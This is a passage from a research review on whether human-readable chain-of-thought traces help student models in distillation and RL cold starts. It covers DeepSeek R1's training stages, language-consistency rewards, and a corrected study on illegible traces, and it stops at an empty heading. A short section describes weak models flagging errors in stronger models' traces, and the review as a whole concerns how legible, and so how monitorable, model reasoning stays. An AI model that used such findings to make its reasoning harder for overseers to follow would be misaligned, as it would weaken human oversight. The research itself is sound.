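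$$P(\text{right digit}) = (1-q) + \frac{q}{10}$$

With $q = 0.7$, the right digit has a probability of 0.37 and each wrong digit 0.07. The right digit is still about five times as common as any other, so a student that already knows arithmetic can treat the errors as noise. With $q = 1$, all ten digits are equally common, so the numbers contain no information, and the student's average fell to 2.7%. This result shows that the student can tolerate many wrong numbers if enough are right, but that content still matters, contrary to the paper's subtitle, which says that only structure does.

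Small differences in the table mean little because AIME 2024, one of the four benchmarks, has only 30 problems. Three of those problems account for 2.5 points of the 3.2-point gap between undamaged traces and traces with wrong answers. The drop of about ten points from shuffling is harder to dismiss.

Guha and colleagues' crude edit stripped phrases such as "wait" from traces, but it also removed most of the working. When Li and colleagues removed all such keywords from their own traces, the average fell only from 66.3% to 63.0%, so the missing working probably caused most of the harm in the earlier experiment.

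### Learning from wrong solutions

A later, larger experiment found that training on wrong answers did little harm. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model attempt 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 correct attempts and 25,778 incorrect ones. They trained students from three model families on either the correct or the incorrect attempts. On mathematics benchmarks, students trained only on incorrect attempts reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones, and improved 94.7% as much. On tests of science, coding and general knowledge, the two groups' average scores differed by about a point.

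The incorrect set is 16% larger, and more of it must come from harder problems, which may offset some of the harm from the errors. A further test suggests that these differences aren't the whole explanation. After training only on wrong solutions, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved from 13.1% to 34.6% on the problems it had trained on. If it had mainly memorised the answers in its training data, its score should have fallen.

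Yu and colleagues' explanation, which they call the Behavioral Hypothesis, is that students mainly learn how to organise a solution, using knowledge they already have. In support, they found that training on many attempts at 500 problems worked about as well as training on a few attempts at each of 16,000. The hypothesis also fits the random-digit result, since a student can ignore a wrong sum only if it can already recognise the right one.

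A correct answer may still make a trace more useful. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) reports that students trained on unfiltered traces beat those trained only on traces with correct answers. But it also cites a 2025 study by Lippmann and Yang in which traces with wrong answers helped, though less than traces with correct ones.

A better score also doesn't mean that the student reasons more accurately. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) audited a medical model before and after distillation on 784 questions that both versions answered correctly. Among the steps that received a clear verdict, the share of wrong ones rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. A developer who trains another model on such a student's traces, and checks only the answers, will pass on more false statements than before. This is a serious drawback in medicine, where a user may act on the reasoning as well as the answer.

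These experiments give the third claim some indirect support. A student model needs steps that follow from one another, as does a person trying to understand an argument. The requirements differ on accuracy, because a student can still learn from a trace full of wrong sums that a person would reject.

### What can a weaker model use?

A trace may be clear to a person, useful to a weaker model, or both. Roytburg and colleagues call the second property weak-to-strong legibility. Their score for a teacher $T$ is the average accuracy of weak models that finish problems from openings of its traces:

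$$U(T) = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x \in \{2, 4, \dots, 100\}} \mu_T(x)$$

Here $\mu_T(x)$ is the share of correct answers the weak models give after seeing the first $x$ percent of the steps. If they solve 20% of the problems at every point in the first half of the trace and 80% at every point in the second half, the score is 50%. A teacher will score low if it skips steps that only a strong model can fill in, even if its prose is tidy.

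The researchers applied this to about 84,000 traces from 12 teachers, covering logic questions from a law school admission test, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Two weak models, with 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, ranked the teachers similarly. More accurate teachers tended to score slightly lower (a correlation of −0.35), and teachers with longer traces tended to score higher (0.68). QwQ-32B, another model that often writes illegible traces, came fourth, just behind R1.

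People's ratings of R1's traces thus seem to conflict with how useful the traces are to weak models. Raters in the CoTemp QA study ranked R1's traces last of four kinds, but in the other study R1's traces helped weak models more than those of most other teachers did. The contrast is only suggestive because the two studies used different tasks and compared different alternatives. The second study also neither had people rate the traces nor trained a student on them.

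When a weak model can use a larger model's traces, it can also help to supervise that model in mathematics, even where a person would find the text hard to read. Roytburg and colleagues inserted errors into some mathematics traces and asked a weak model to judge whether each trace was correct. The higher a teacher's score, the more often the weak model was right when it flagged a trace as wrong, with a correlation of 0.90 across teachers. On graduate-level science, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because a weak model lacks the facts it would need to check a claim.

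### Can a reader tell which steps matter?

Even a perfectly clear trace may not show which of its steps led to the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared how important a step looks with how much it changes the outcome. They measure importance as the step's advantage:

$$A(s_t, a_t) = Q(s_t, a_t) - V(s_t)$$

$V(s_t)$ is the probability that the model will reach its original final answer if it continues from the text so far. $Q(s_t, a_t)$ is the same probability after the model has added step $a_t$. The researchers estimated both by generating 50 continuations from each point in the trace.

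In one geometry solution, the model flags a possible error twice. The first time, it writes that it will check the problem setup, and the probability does not change. The second time, it writes that it may have put point A in the wrong place, finds a sign error, and the probability rises from about 52% to 94%. A reader would have little reason to think one remark matters more than the other.

Steps like the second are rare. Du and colleagues count a step as consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it changes the probability by more than ten percentage points. In traces from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, only 1.8% of steps qualified.

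The researchers then asked language models to pick out these steps from the text. The importance values are estimates, so even a perfect judge could not agree with them completely. The best judge without special training scored one-ninth of the researchers' estimate of the achievable maximum. Training helped mostly on traces with wrong answers, where the trained judges reached about half of the maximum, compared with only 10% to 20% on traces with correct answers. Part of this difference may be an artefact, because a trace with a wrong answer often goes wrong at the final step, which is easy to guess.

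The judges did worst on traces with correct answers, which are the ones a developer would want a student to imitate. This weakens both the second and third claims of the surplus argument. An editor who understands every sentence may still not know which to protect, expand or cut. However, the judges were language models, and the traces came from small models working on mathematics. Human experts might do better.

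A step with a low advantage can still be necessary. If a model can reliably evaluate part of a logical formula, writing that part down barely changes its chance of success, although the solution depends on it. Li and colleagues found that a student trained on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted performed worse than before training. Keeping only the 2% of steps that change the outcome would therefore probably remove most of what a student could learn from the trace.

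### Would the results hold for longer work?

A defender of readable traces can reply that these experiments are too small and narrow. The questions in CoTemp QA need one or two facts from a list, a maze needs one fixed procedure, and a competition problem has a short answer that a student may be able to recompute from the question. In a software project or a scientific investigation, a model may rely on an early conclusion for hours. If a student has learned to make confident false statements, one of them could invalidate all the work that depends on it, and there may be no answer check to reveal the error. None of these experiments trained students on damaged traces from this kind of work.

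Some results hint that this reply is right. On CoTemp QA, correct traces were worse than incorrect ones for the smallest students but better for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the maze experiment, irrelevant traces lost their benefit when the student was a pretrained model. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* limits its conclusions to question answering and to the models it used. That paper, the study of human ratings and the maze experiment also all come from Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, which has published a polemic on the subject, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be.

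The reply is weaker against the experiments on wrong solutions. These come from other groups, use realistic mathematics traces and include a student with 32 billion parameters, so scale alone doesn't seem to make correctness essential. The experiments don't show whether it becomes essential when the work is long and the student cannot rely on what it already knows.

Readable traces may also be easier for a student model to learn from because it was pretrained on enormous amounts of human writing and already assigns ordinary prose a high probability. When a trace uses strange words or a private shorthand, part of the training goes into learning the wording instead of the reasoning. The small maze models could not show this effect because they had never learned any human language. REDIST's success with the student's own drafts is consistent with this explanation. But text that is familiar to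 a model isn't always clear to a person. For example, a trace that switches between English and Chinese may confuse most human readers but cause no trouble for a model that learned both languages.

The direct test would be to rewrite one set of traces so that people can no longer follow them, for example by replacing common words with arbitrary ones throughout, while keeping the content, the order of the steps and the length the same. If a large student learned as much from the rewritten set on long tasks, the third claim would be false. None of the experiments here made that comparison. They damaged the facts, the relevance or the order of a trace, or compared kinds of text that differed in several ways at once. On present evidence, a student needs steps that build on one another and enough correct content to learn from, and a text can have both without being easy for a person to read. The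 illegible text that sometimes emerges during RL may or may not have both, because nobody designed it to preserve either.

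## Do readable examples make reinforcement learning work better?

Most of the experiments so far tested students straight after SFT, but developers also use traces as a cold start for RL, as DeepSeek did. Results from cold starts could support the surplus argument even if readability makes little difference to imitation, because a small set of well-chosen examples might affect everything the model learns afterwards.

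### Why the starting point matters

RL with verifiable rewards can reinforce only what a model already does at least occasionally. The reason lies in how GRPO, the algorithm behind R1, calculates an attempt's advantage: its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a group has 16 attempts and that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0:

| Right answers in the group | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
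|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0 | 0 | (none) | 0 |
| 2 of 16 | 0.125 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 16 of 16 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (none) |

When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so the difference between them is 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, so training software typically adds a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The model learns nothing about how to solve the question, however much computation the attempts used. When two attempts succeed, training favours them over the other 14, and each success has seven times the weight of each failure.

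A cold start can therefore help RL without making the model reliable. If the model solves a question in 0.1% of its attempts, about one group in 63 contains a success. If example traces raise that rate to 12.5%, nearly nine groups in ten contain one, and RL can improve the model from there.

In *R3S*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to reason in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. When a whole group of attempts at a translated question failed but the model had solved the English version, they gave it roughly the first 200 tokens of one of its own correct English solutions and let it try again. This produced at least one right answer for about 70% to 80% of these questions. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding the hints to an otherwise identical training method raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the right language from 44.1%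 to 46.5%.

### Checking and backtracking

Example traces can also show a model useful habits, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL needs a model to have these habits at the start. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

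Two models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, started with similarly low scores and went through the same RL. Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before RL, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama.

The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown traces that showed specific reasoning habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before RL. With traces that included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. Traces with the same habits but only wrong answers worked equally well. As RL went on, Llama checked its work and backtracked more often. When the examples had also included setting subgoals and working backwards from the target, Llama used those two habits less.

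Two control sets tested whether the extra text alone explained the gain. One contained empty traces, and the other contained placeholder tokens that made the traces as long as the real ones. When seeded with either set, Llama ended at about 30% to 35%, no better than without a cold start. A seed therefore needs useful steps as well as tokens. But the placeholders contained no reasoning, so this control doesn't show whether a seed would work if it contained the same checks and corrections in a form people couldn't read.

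Qwen's behaviour late in training suggests that the wording of its reasoning may matter less than the habit of trying alternatives. At first it wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it left out most of the explanation, including comments on failed attempts, but still tried one combination after another until it found the answer.

Examples from Countdown might teach habits that are useful only in that game, so Gandhi and colleagues also used mathematical web pages. They selected pages that showed the four habits, had a model rewrite them as questions with reasoning and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the result. After RL on Countdown, this version matched Qwen, while a version trained on pages with little sign of the habits improved much less. Llama can therefore learn the habits from more general text, although the final test was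 still Countdown.

### Long traces and designed traces

*Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compared long and short traces as preparation for RL on mathematics. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces for 7,500 MATH problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct wrote short solutions. The researchers kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on different amounts of each kind.

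On MATH-500, the students trained on long traces passed 70% and were still improving with more data, while those trained on short solutions levelled off below 55%. RL then added more than 3 points to the long-trace students and almost nothing to the short-trace students, even though the short-trace students had more room to improve. Different teacher models may also have contributed to these results, as may the RL reward, which penalised long wrong attempts less than short wrong ones and so may have favoured students that already wrote at length.

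A second comparison bears more directly on whether people should design the reasoning. The researchers constructed one set of long traces from a fixed list of actions: clarify the problem, decompose it, solve a step, reflect and answer. They distilled another set from QwQ, whose long reasoning had not followed such a plan. Each set had about 200,000 examples. The scores are in percent:

| Seed | Stage | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions) |
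|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | After SFT | 48.2 | 2.9 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Constructed | After RL | 52.4 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Distilled | After SFT | 54.1 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
| Distilled | After RL | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

On MATH-500, RL added 4.2 points to the model with the constructed seed and 5.3 to the model with the distilled seed. Yeo and colleagues' conclusion that RL could significantly improve only the model with the distilled seed is therefore too strong for that benchmark. The difference is clearer on TheoremQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover material outside the training problems.

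DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that human priors improved its cold start. In this comparison, the more deliberately designed set of seed traces did worse. But different models wrote the two sets, so the designed traces may have done worse because their reasoning was poorer, rather than because of a flaw in human design.

### Does a better start lead to a better finish?

In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had R1 write solutions to mathematics and programming questions, and built seven SFT sets from them with between 36,000 and 2.2 million examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set, then put several of the resulting models through the same RL training. Before RL, the model trained on the largest set scored 6.6 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained on the fifth set. After RL on mathematics, the gap was 1.6 points.

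The model with the stronger start still finished ahead, as the paper emphasises, but RL removed about three quarters of its lead. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for each model's score, so sampling noise alone could plausibly account for the remaining gap.

In some cases, the model that scores higher after SFT scores lower after RL. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, training hundreds of models and using more than a million GPU hours. Repeating the same SFT data for more passes kept raising a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's score after SFT, but its score after RL stopped improving after two passes. Training on the shortest examples gave a quick early gain but a worse final result than training on a random selection. With Qwen3-4B, more SFT raised the score before RL but lowered the score after it.

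These results need not contradict AceReason's. AceReason's best seed had more questions and more solutions to each, whereas Kang and colleagues got their misleading scores from repetition or easy examples. A model can score well by learning to use one approach very consistently, which leaves few alternatives to explore during RL.

Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, predicted the result of RL much better than the ordinary pass@1 score. When Kang and colleagues compared seeds made from different selections of data, the models' ranking by pass@64 after SFT correlated with their ranking after RL at 0.94 for Llama and 0.98 for Mistral, compared with 0.69 and 0.70 for pass@1. We would expect this from the advantage calculation, because RL depends on finding an occasional success.

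### Cold starts for agents

An agent takes actions as well as writing text, so a seed can also teach it when to act. In *ASTER*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Without a suitable start, RL often led to what they call interaction collapse, in which the model does nearly all the reasoning itself and runs code only for a trivial check at the end.

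They built 45,000 correct example solutions with another model and sorted them by how often each one used the code tool. They then fine-tuned the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on different subsets and applied the same RL. The ranking on AIME 2025 was:

1. the 4,000 examples with at least nine tool calls
2. all 45,000 examples
3. the 37,000 examples with at most five calls
4. the 22,000 examples with at most one call

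The smallest set gave the best result, so the number of examples can't explain it. If every set received the same number of passes, the model trained on the smallest set also went through far less SFT, which could have helped preserve its variety. But less SFT doesn't explain why the full set beat both smaller sets with few calls.

The cold start initially made the model less accurate. The original model, reasoning in text alone, scored 72.7% on AIME 2025. After SFT on the tool-heavy examples it scored 54.6%, and after RL it reached 85.0%. A developer who chose cold-start examples by the model's score right after SFT would have rejected these. Two datasets from earlier projects, in which most examples used the tool only once or twice, led to no better results after RL than skipping the cold start.

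Counting tool calls doesn't require anyone to follow the reasoning, so *MedAction* (2026) provides better evidence for inspecting the steps. It compared two seeds for models that diagnose patients over several turns. One contained examples selected by whether the final diagnosis was correct, and the other used a finer filter on individual turns. With the same turn-by-turn training format, the finer filter raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 47% to 53% after SFT and from 64% to 69% after RL, so most of the advantage remained after RL. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the lead was only 2 points at both stages.

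This partly supports the second claim of the surplus argument, because a developer needs to know what happened within an example to filter it by turn. But the filtering doesn't have to involve a person, and an agent's record of actions can be easier for software to assess than a long passage of reasoning.

### Can a seed set the language of reasoning?

Reasoning models often switch to English when they receive a question in another language. In the R3S study, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student was particularly weak at writing in the five target languages, so Liu and colleagues gave it a cold start. They had Qwen3-8B answer English questions directly in each target language and kept only correct answers that stayed in that language. They then used the cold-start model as the starting point for several kinds of RL.

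When RL rewarded only correct answers, just 1.3% of the model's traces on non-English mathematics questions were in the question's language, compared with 19.3% for the original model before the cold start. The model evidently got correct answers more easily in English, so it stopped reasoning in the question's language as the cold start had taught it to do.

Adding a reward of 0.1 for using the right language raised the average to 81.0%, but the model still gave no correct answers when reasoning in Korean. The full R3S method, which gave full reward only to correct responses in the right language, reached 99.9%. Two stronger Qwen3 models reached 99.9% with just the small language reward and no cold start. A seed can therefore introduce a language of reasoning, but the reward determines whether the model keeps using it. The same may be true of readability in general, which would help explain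 R1's often illegible traces.

### The case for RL without a cold start

R1-Zero shows that a sufficiently capable model can do without examples of reasoning. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. R1-Zero scored higher than R1 on GPQA Diamond (75.8% against 71.5%) and on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% against 78.8%), but much lower on LiveCodeBench (50.0% against 65.9%). R1's later training also contributed to these differences.

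The model's initial success rate of 15.6% matters more than its number of parameters. If a model solves a question 15.6% of the time, 93% of groups of 16 attempts will include at least one success. Questions vary in difficulty, and the model must have failed some of them almost every time, but RL had many successes to learn from right away. A larger model is more likely to start with a success rate this high.

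DeepSeek deliberately skipped SFT because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored, and that RL without them might find better ones. When it later added a cold start for R1, the model's scores did fall on some tests. Kang and colleagues' results with repeated and short examples show that imitation can narrow later learning. However, *Diverse Reasoning Paths Matter* (2026) cites work in which SFT increased the number of different correct solutions a model could produce.

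Direct comparisons in smaller models have given mixed results. Yeo and colleagues compared RL with and without long-trace SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) and *VideoAuto-R1* (2026) made similar comparisons, the first for a model that recommends products and the second for one that answers questions about videos. The recommendation scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how near the top of a list the model places the right items. The other scores are percentages.

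| Model and test | RL alone | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model, average of four benchmarks | 41.0 | 49.7 |
| Recommendation model, video games | 0.515 | 0.596 |
| Recommendation model, industrial products | 0.709 | 0.818 |
| Video model, VideoMME | 66.1 | 61.7 |
| Video model, MVBench | 71.2 | 64.3 |
| Video model, VideoMMMU | 56.4 | 53.5 |

The recommendation model also gained from the cold start in the two other product areas tested, by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In the mathematics comparison, the model scored 47.3 after SFT alone, so RL added only 2.4 points after the cold start, compared with 19.8 when it began from the base model. The cold start improved the final model mostly by teaching it directly, and doesn't seem to have made each round of RL more productive. Yeo and colleagues also used different rewards and length limits for the two runs. They say that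 SFT makes training easier but is not strictly necessary.

SFT on existing traces lowered the video model's VideoMME score from 66.0% to 60.1%, and RL recovered little of the loss. *VideoAuto-R1* attributes this to low-quality traces. Training on ordinary written reasoning before RL can therefore be worse than skipping that step.

The amount of SFT matters too. *SPEAR* (2026) split a fixed set of mathematics questions between SFT and its version of RL, and got the best result with 30% for SFT. Results declined beyond that share, but every question added to SFT was one fewer for RL, so the cause may be either too much imitation or too little RL. A cold start can also help simply because the task's format is unfamiliar. In *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026), a model had to write and update summaries of a user's preferences, and its rewards rose steadily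 only if it was first trained on examples of the task.

### What part of the benefit needs a reader?

Several of these benefits depend only on properties that software can measure. AceReason needed many questions and solutions, ASTER needed a count of tool calls, and pass@64 needs only an answer check. A developer could apply all of these measurements to illegible traces, but they don't guarantee that the traces preserve the useful habits a good seed needs.

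Readability helps more directly when a developer wants to choose those habits. Gandhi and colleagues could ask Claude for backtracking and have another model check the output for it, because backtracking appears in ordinary language. With illegible traces, a developer could still try many seeds and keep the one that led to the best RL result, but each trial would require a full or partial RL run. Readable traces may therefore reduce the compute needed to find a good seed without making that seed any better for RL.

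Readable examples may also help because they resemble text the model saw in pretraining. In a common source of pretraining data, Yeo and colleagues found web discussions in which people proposed several approaches, noticed errors and changed course. They suggest that models first learn these habits from human dialogue. If so, an example in familiar prose may be an efficient way to bring out habits the model already has. This link is plausible but unproven, because they did not remove such text and retrain a model.

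R1-Zero shows that RL itself doesn't require readable text. We don't know whether it would have improved faster or further from a readable seed than from an illegible one with the same content. As with SFT, none of these studies made that comparison. Their seeds differed in length, habits, quality or source, and almost all were text that a person could at least partly follow.

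## What does it cost to keep traces readable?

Keeping traces readable could make a model less accurate, take more computing time, or keep RL from finding better ways of reasoning. The fourth claim of the surplus argument is that the gain outweighs these drawbacks. DeepSeek's results are a good place to look for them, because the company trained R1-Zero without regard for readability and then took several measures to make R1 easier to read.

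### R1's scores at each stage

*DeepSeek-R1* gives test scores for R1-Zero, the finished R1 and three models in between. The scores below are percentages. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several programming languages, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

| Test | R1-Zero | After the cold start | After the first RL | After SFT on 800,000 samples | Finished R1 |
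|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 94.2 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

DeepSeek made the cold-start model by fine-tuning V3-Base, the same model R1-Zero started from, on a few thousand readable examples. V3-Base solved 15.6% of AIME problems when R1-Zero's training began. Fine-tuning raised the score to 59.0%, which is about 70% of the improvement R1-Zero got from its whole RL run, where it reached 77.9%. The cold-start model's lower score therefore reflects a smaller gain from the same base rather than a loss of ability R1-Zero already had. DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small size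 of the cold-start set.

The model after the first RL stage is a fairer comparison for R1-Zero. Both started from V3-Base and were trained by RL on 16 attempts at each question, but only the later model was also trained on readable examples and rewarded for keeping to one language. It scored 4 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, 5 lower on GPQA Diamond and 14 lower on CNMO. The two tied on MATH-500, and the more readable model scored 13.5 points higher on LiveCodeBench.

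Even this comparison doesn't isolate readability. For the last part of its training, R1-Zero could write up to 65,536 tokens per attempt, while the other model was limited to 32,768. DeepSeek reports that R1-Zero's scores and response length both jumped when its limit rose. R1-Zero also trained for about 198 hours, while all of R1's training took about 80 hours on the same number of processors. The longer training and higher token limit could account for R1-Zero's lead in mathematics and science. Its weakness in coding may come partly from poor formatting, since a program in the wrong format can fail its tests even if its approach is right.

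DeepSeek then fine-tuned V3-Base on the filtered 800,000-sample set. On AIME, CNMO, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, the resulting model beat the one that had written the reasoning traces, and on MATH-500 it trailed by half a point. The readability filters therefore caused no obvious loss in performance, but DeepSeek also discarded wrong answers and added other data, including software engineering tasks, and gains from those changes may have hidden a loss.

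The finished R1 also went through general training and more RL, so the gaps between its scores and R1-Zero's don't measure the performance lost to readability either.

### Rewarding a model for staying in one language

DeepSeek did test one of its measures separately. During R1's RL, it added a language consistency reward to the reward for a right answer:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the trace}}$$

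A trace with 90 English words out of 100 earns 0.9 when the target is English. To see how this could affect learning, suppose that a right answer earns 1 and the model makes four attempts at an English question. The table leaves out the reward for format:

| Attempt | Reward for the answer | Advantage | Reward with language added | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all English | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
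| Right, half English | 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, all English | 0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

A wrong answer written entirely in English never gets a higher reward than a right answer in mixed languages, so the reward doesn't favor consistent language over accuracy on any single question. But the right answer in mixed languages now gets less than a third of its former weight. If it contained a useful method that the other right answer lacked, the model will learn that method more slowly. When all four answers are right, they differ only in the language reward, and training discourages the mixed-language one.

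DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward on its 7-billion-parameter distilled student, which also began to mix languages during RL. Without the reward, the student's traces became steadily less consistent in language. With it, they stayed consistent and mathematics scores were about the same, but coding scores were slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people preferred the result.

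This is DeepSeek's cleanest estimate of how much performance a model loses when its traces are kept readable, but it covers only language consistency. A trace can be entirely in English and still make no sense, and someone who reads both languages may have no trouble with a mixed one. The experiment also used a small student model that had already learned from filtered traces, so the loss might be larger for a model like R1-Zero.

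Other developers report little or no loss. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) reports that RL on mathematics and code made the model mix English, Chinese and Russian. To prevent this, Mistral translated a tenth of its English problems into six languages and added a reward of 0.1 when the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. The model then followed the user's language closely and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks.

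Penalizing messy text may even help training. *T1* (2025) describes an RL recipe that gives a reward of −1 to any response with repetition, excessive length, garbled characters or mixed languages. Its developers had seen their model drift into fluent but semantically irregular text, and they credit the penalty with preventing training from collapsing. Because the penalty covers several faults, we can't tell how much the rule on mixed languages helped. But it shows that readability and successful training can go together, at least when the model would otherwise break down.

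In one training stage of Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), any non-English token in the response to an English prompt reduces the reward to 10 points below the lowest in the batch. This rule is much harsher than DeepSeek's because it ranks a good response with one foreign word below every bad response written entirely in English. A developer who wants to measure what is lost by keeping traces readable therefore also has to specify how strictly to enforce readability.

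### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

The language reward would be harmful if models switched languages for a good reason. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested this with QwQ-32B-Preview in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. When they gave it MATH-500 in Chinese, it switched language on 77.4% of the problems, about seven times per problem on average. Some switches are obviously useful. For example, the English word "undefined" takes one token and has a precise mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens and are more ambiguous.

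The researchers then blocked English words as the model wrote, so that it had to reason in Chinese. Its accuracy on the Chinese version of MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, too much to be chance. But the same restriction improved its accuracy on fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam. The model had probably learned this material better in Chinese but still tended to switch to English.

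Li, Xin and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help, and used it to allow, block or force switches. This raised accuracy by an average of 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the entrance exam questions. The gains varied considerably between repetitions, but they suggest that some switches are useful and others harmful.

RL can make language mixing more common. In checkpoints from another model's RL training, attempts that mixed languages were correct more often than single-language attempts at the same question, so GRPO reinforced them. A language reward counteracts this pressure. The researchers say they could not separate the effect of RL from that of other training stages.

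The 5.6-point loss probably overstates what a developer would lose. QwQ-32B-Preview was not trained under the restriction, and the researchers note that blocking words may itself lower performance. DeepSeek's student model could adapt during RL, and its mathematics scores held steady. The loss also depends on the language of the question. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on only 0.6% of problems in the English version of MATH-500, so requiring English would have changed almost nothing there.

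The loss of accuracy can be much larger in other languages. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) translated difficult questions into ten languages and asked models to reason in a chosen language. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student reasoned in that language on only 46% of AIME questions. When they began the trace with a sentence in the chosen language, the share rose to 98%, but accuracy fell from 25.5% to 17.0%. On easier school mathematics, the same opening raised accuracy slightly, from 70.2% to 71.7%.

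Fine-tuning on 100 or 250 examples per language made a 7-billion-parameter student more likely to reason in Japanese, Thai or Telugu, but lowered its accuracy. A likely reason is that DeepSeek's training traces for mathematics are mostly in English and Chinese, so the student had learned long reasoning in those two languages and had to transfer it to a third from few examples. If so, part of the accuracy loss comes from a shortage of readable training traces in the user's language, which a developer could fix.

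### Does RL produce gibberish?

Traces that nobody can follow in any language are a more serious problem than mixed languages. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Arun Jose had GPT-4o rate the legibility of traces from 14 models on GPQA Diamond. R1, R1-Zero, QwQ and Qwen3-235B wrote more illegible text late in a trace and on harder questions. DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model with R1 and R1-Zero, almost never wrote such text, so Jose concluded that RL was the likely cause.

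RL may make traces less legible because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a successful attempt contains a stray word, RL reinforces that word as strongly as the step that solved the problem. This would explain why two models distilled from R1 wrote more legibly than R1 in Jose's test, since they learned from filtered traces without going through RL. Qwen3-235B went through SFT on clean traces twice, and the second round, after RL, could have restored some legibility.

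The result for R1 has since collapsed. Jose had used R1 through an online service that passed his requests to a hosting company, Targon. The writer nostalgebraist suspected that the host had set up the model incorrectly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code, questions and judge but a different host, Novita:

| Result for R1 | Targon | Novita |
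|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score (higher is worse) | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces with a score of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Right answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partly right answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5. On the questions whose original traces were least legible, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. A faulty setup that produces both gibberish and mistakes would explain this pattern well. DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nobody can compare either host with an official version. Jose found the new results convincing and conceded that the paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He expects QwQ's results to depend less on the host but isn't confident.

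If R1 usually writes traces that people can follow, its success as a teacher does not show that students can learn well from illegible text. The original scores had made it look as if it did. DeepSeek's complaints about R1-Zero's readability still stand, since they came from the company's own use of the model.

*What counts as illegible reasoning?* reports similar difficulty reproducing illegible traces with open models, and warns about relying on AI judges to detect them. Different judges gave inconsistent scores, and some may have marked traces down for containing Chinese that made sense in context. Jose has also said that his judge sometimes gave poor scores to legible but difficult reasoning.

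### Is the illegible text useful?

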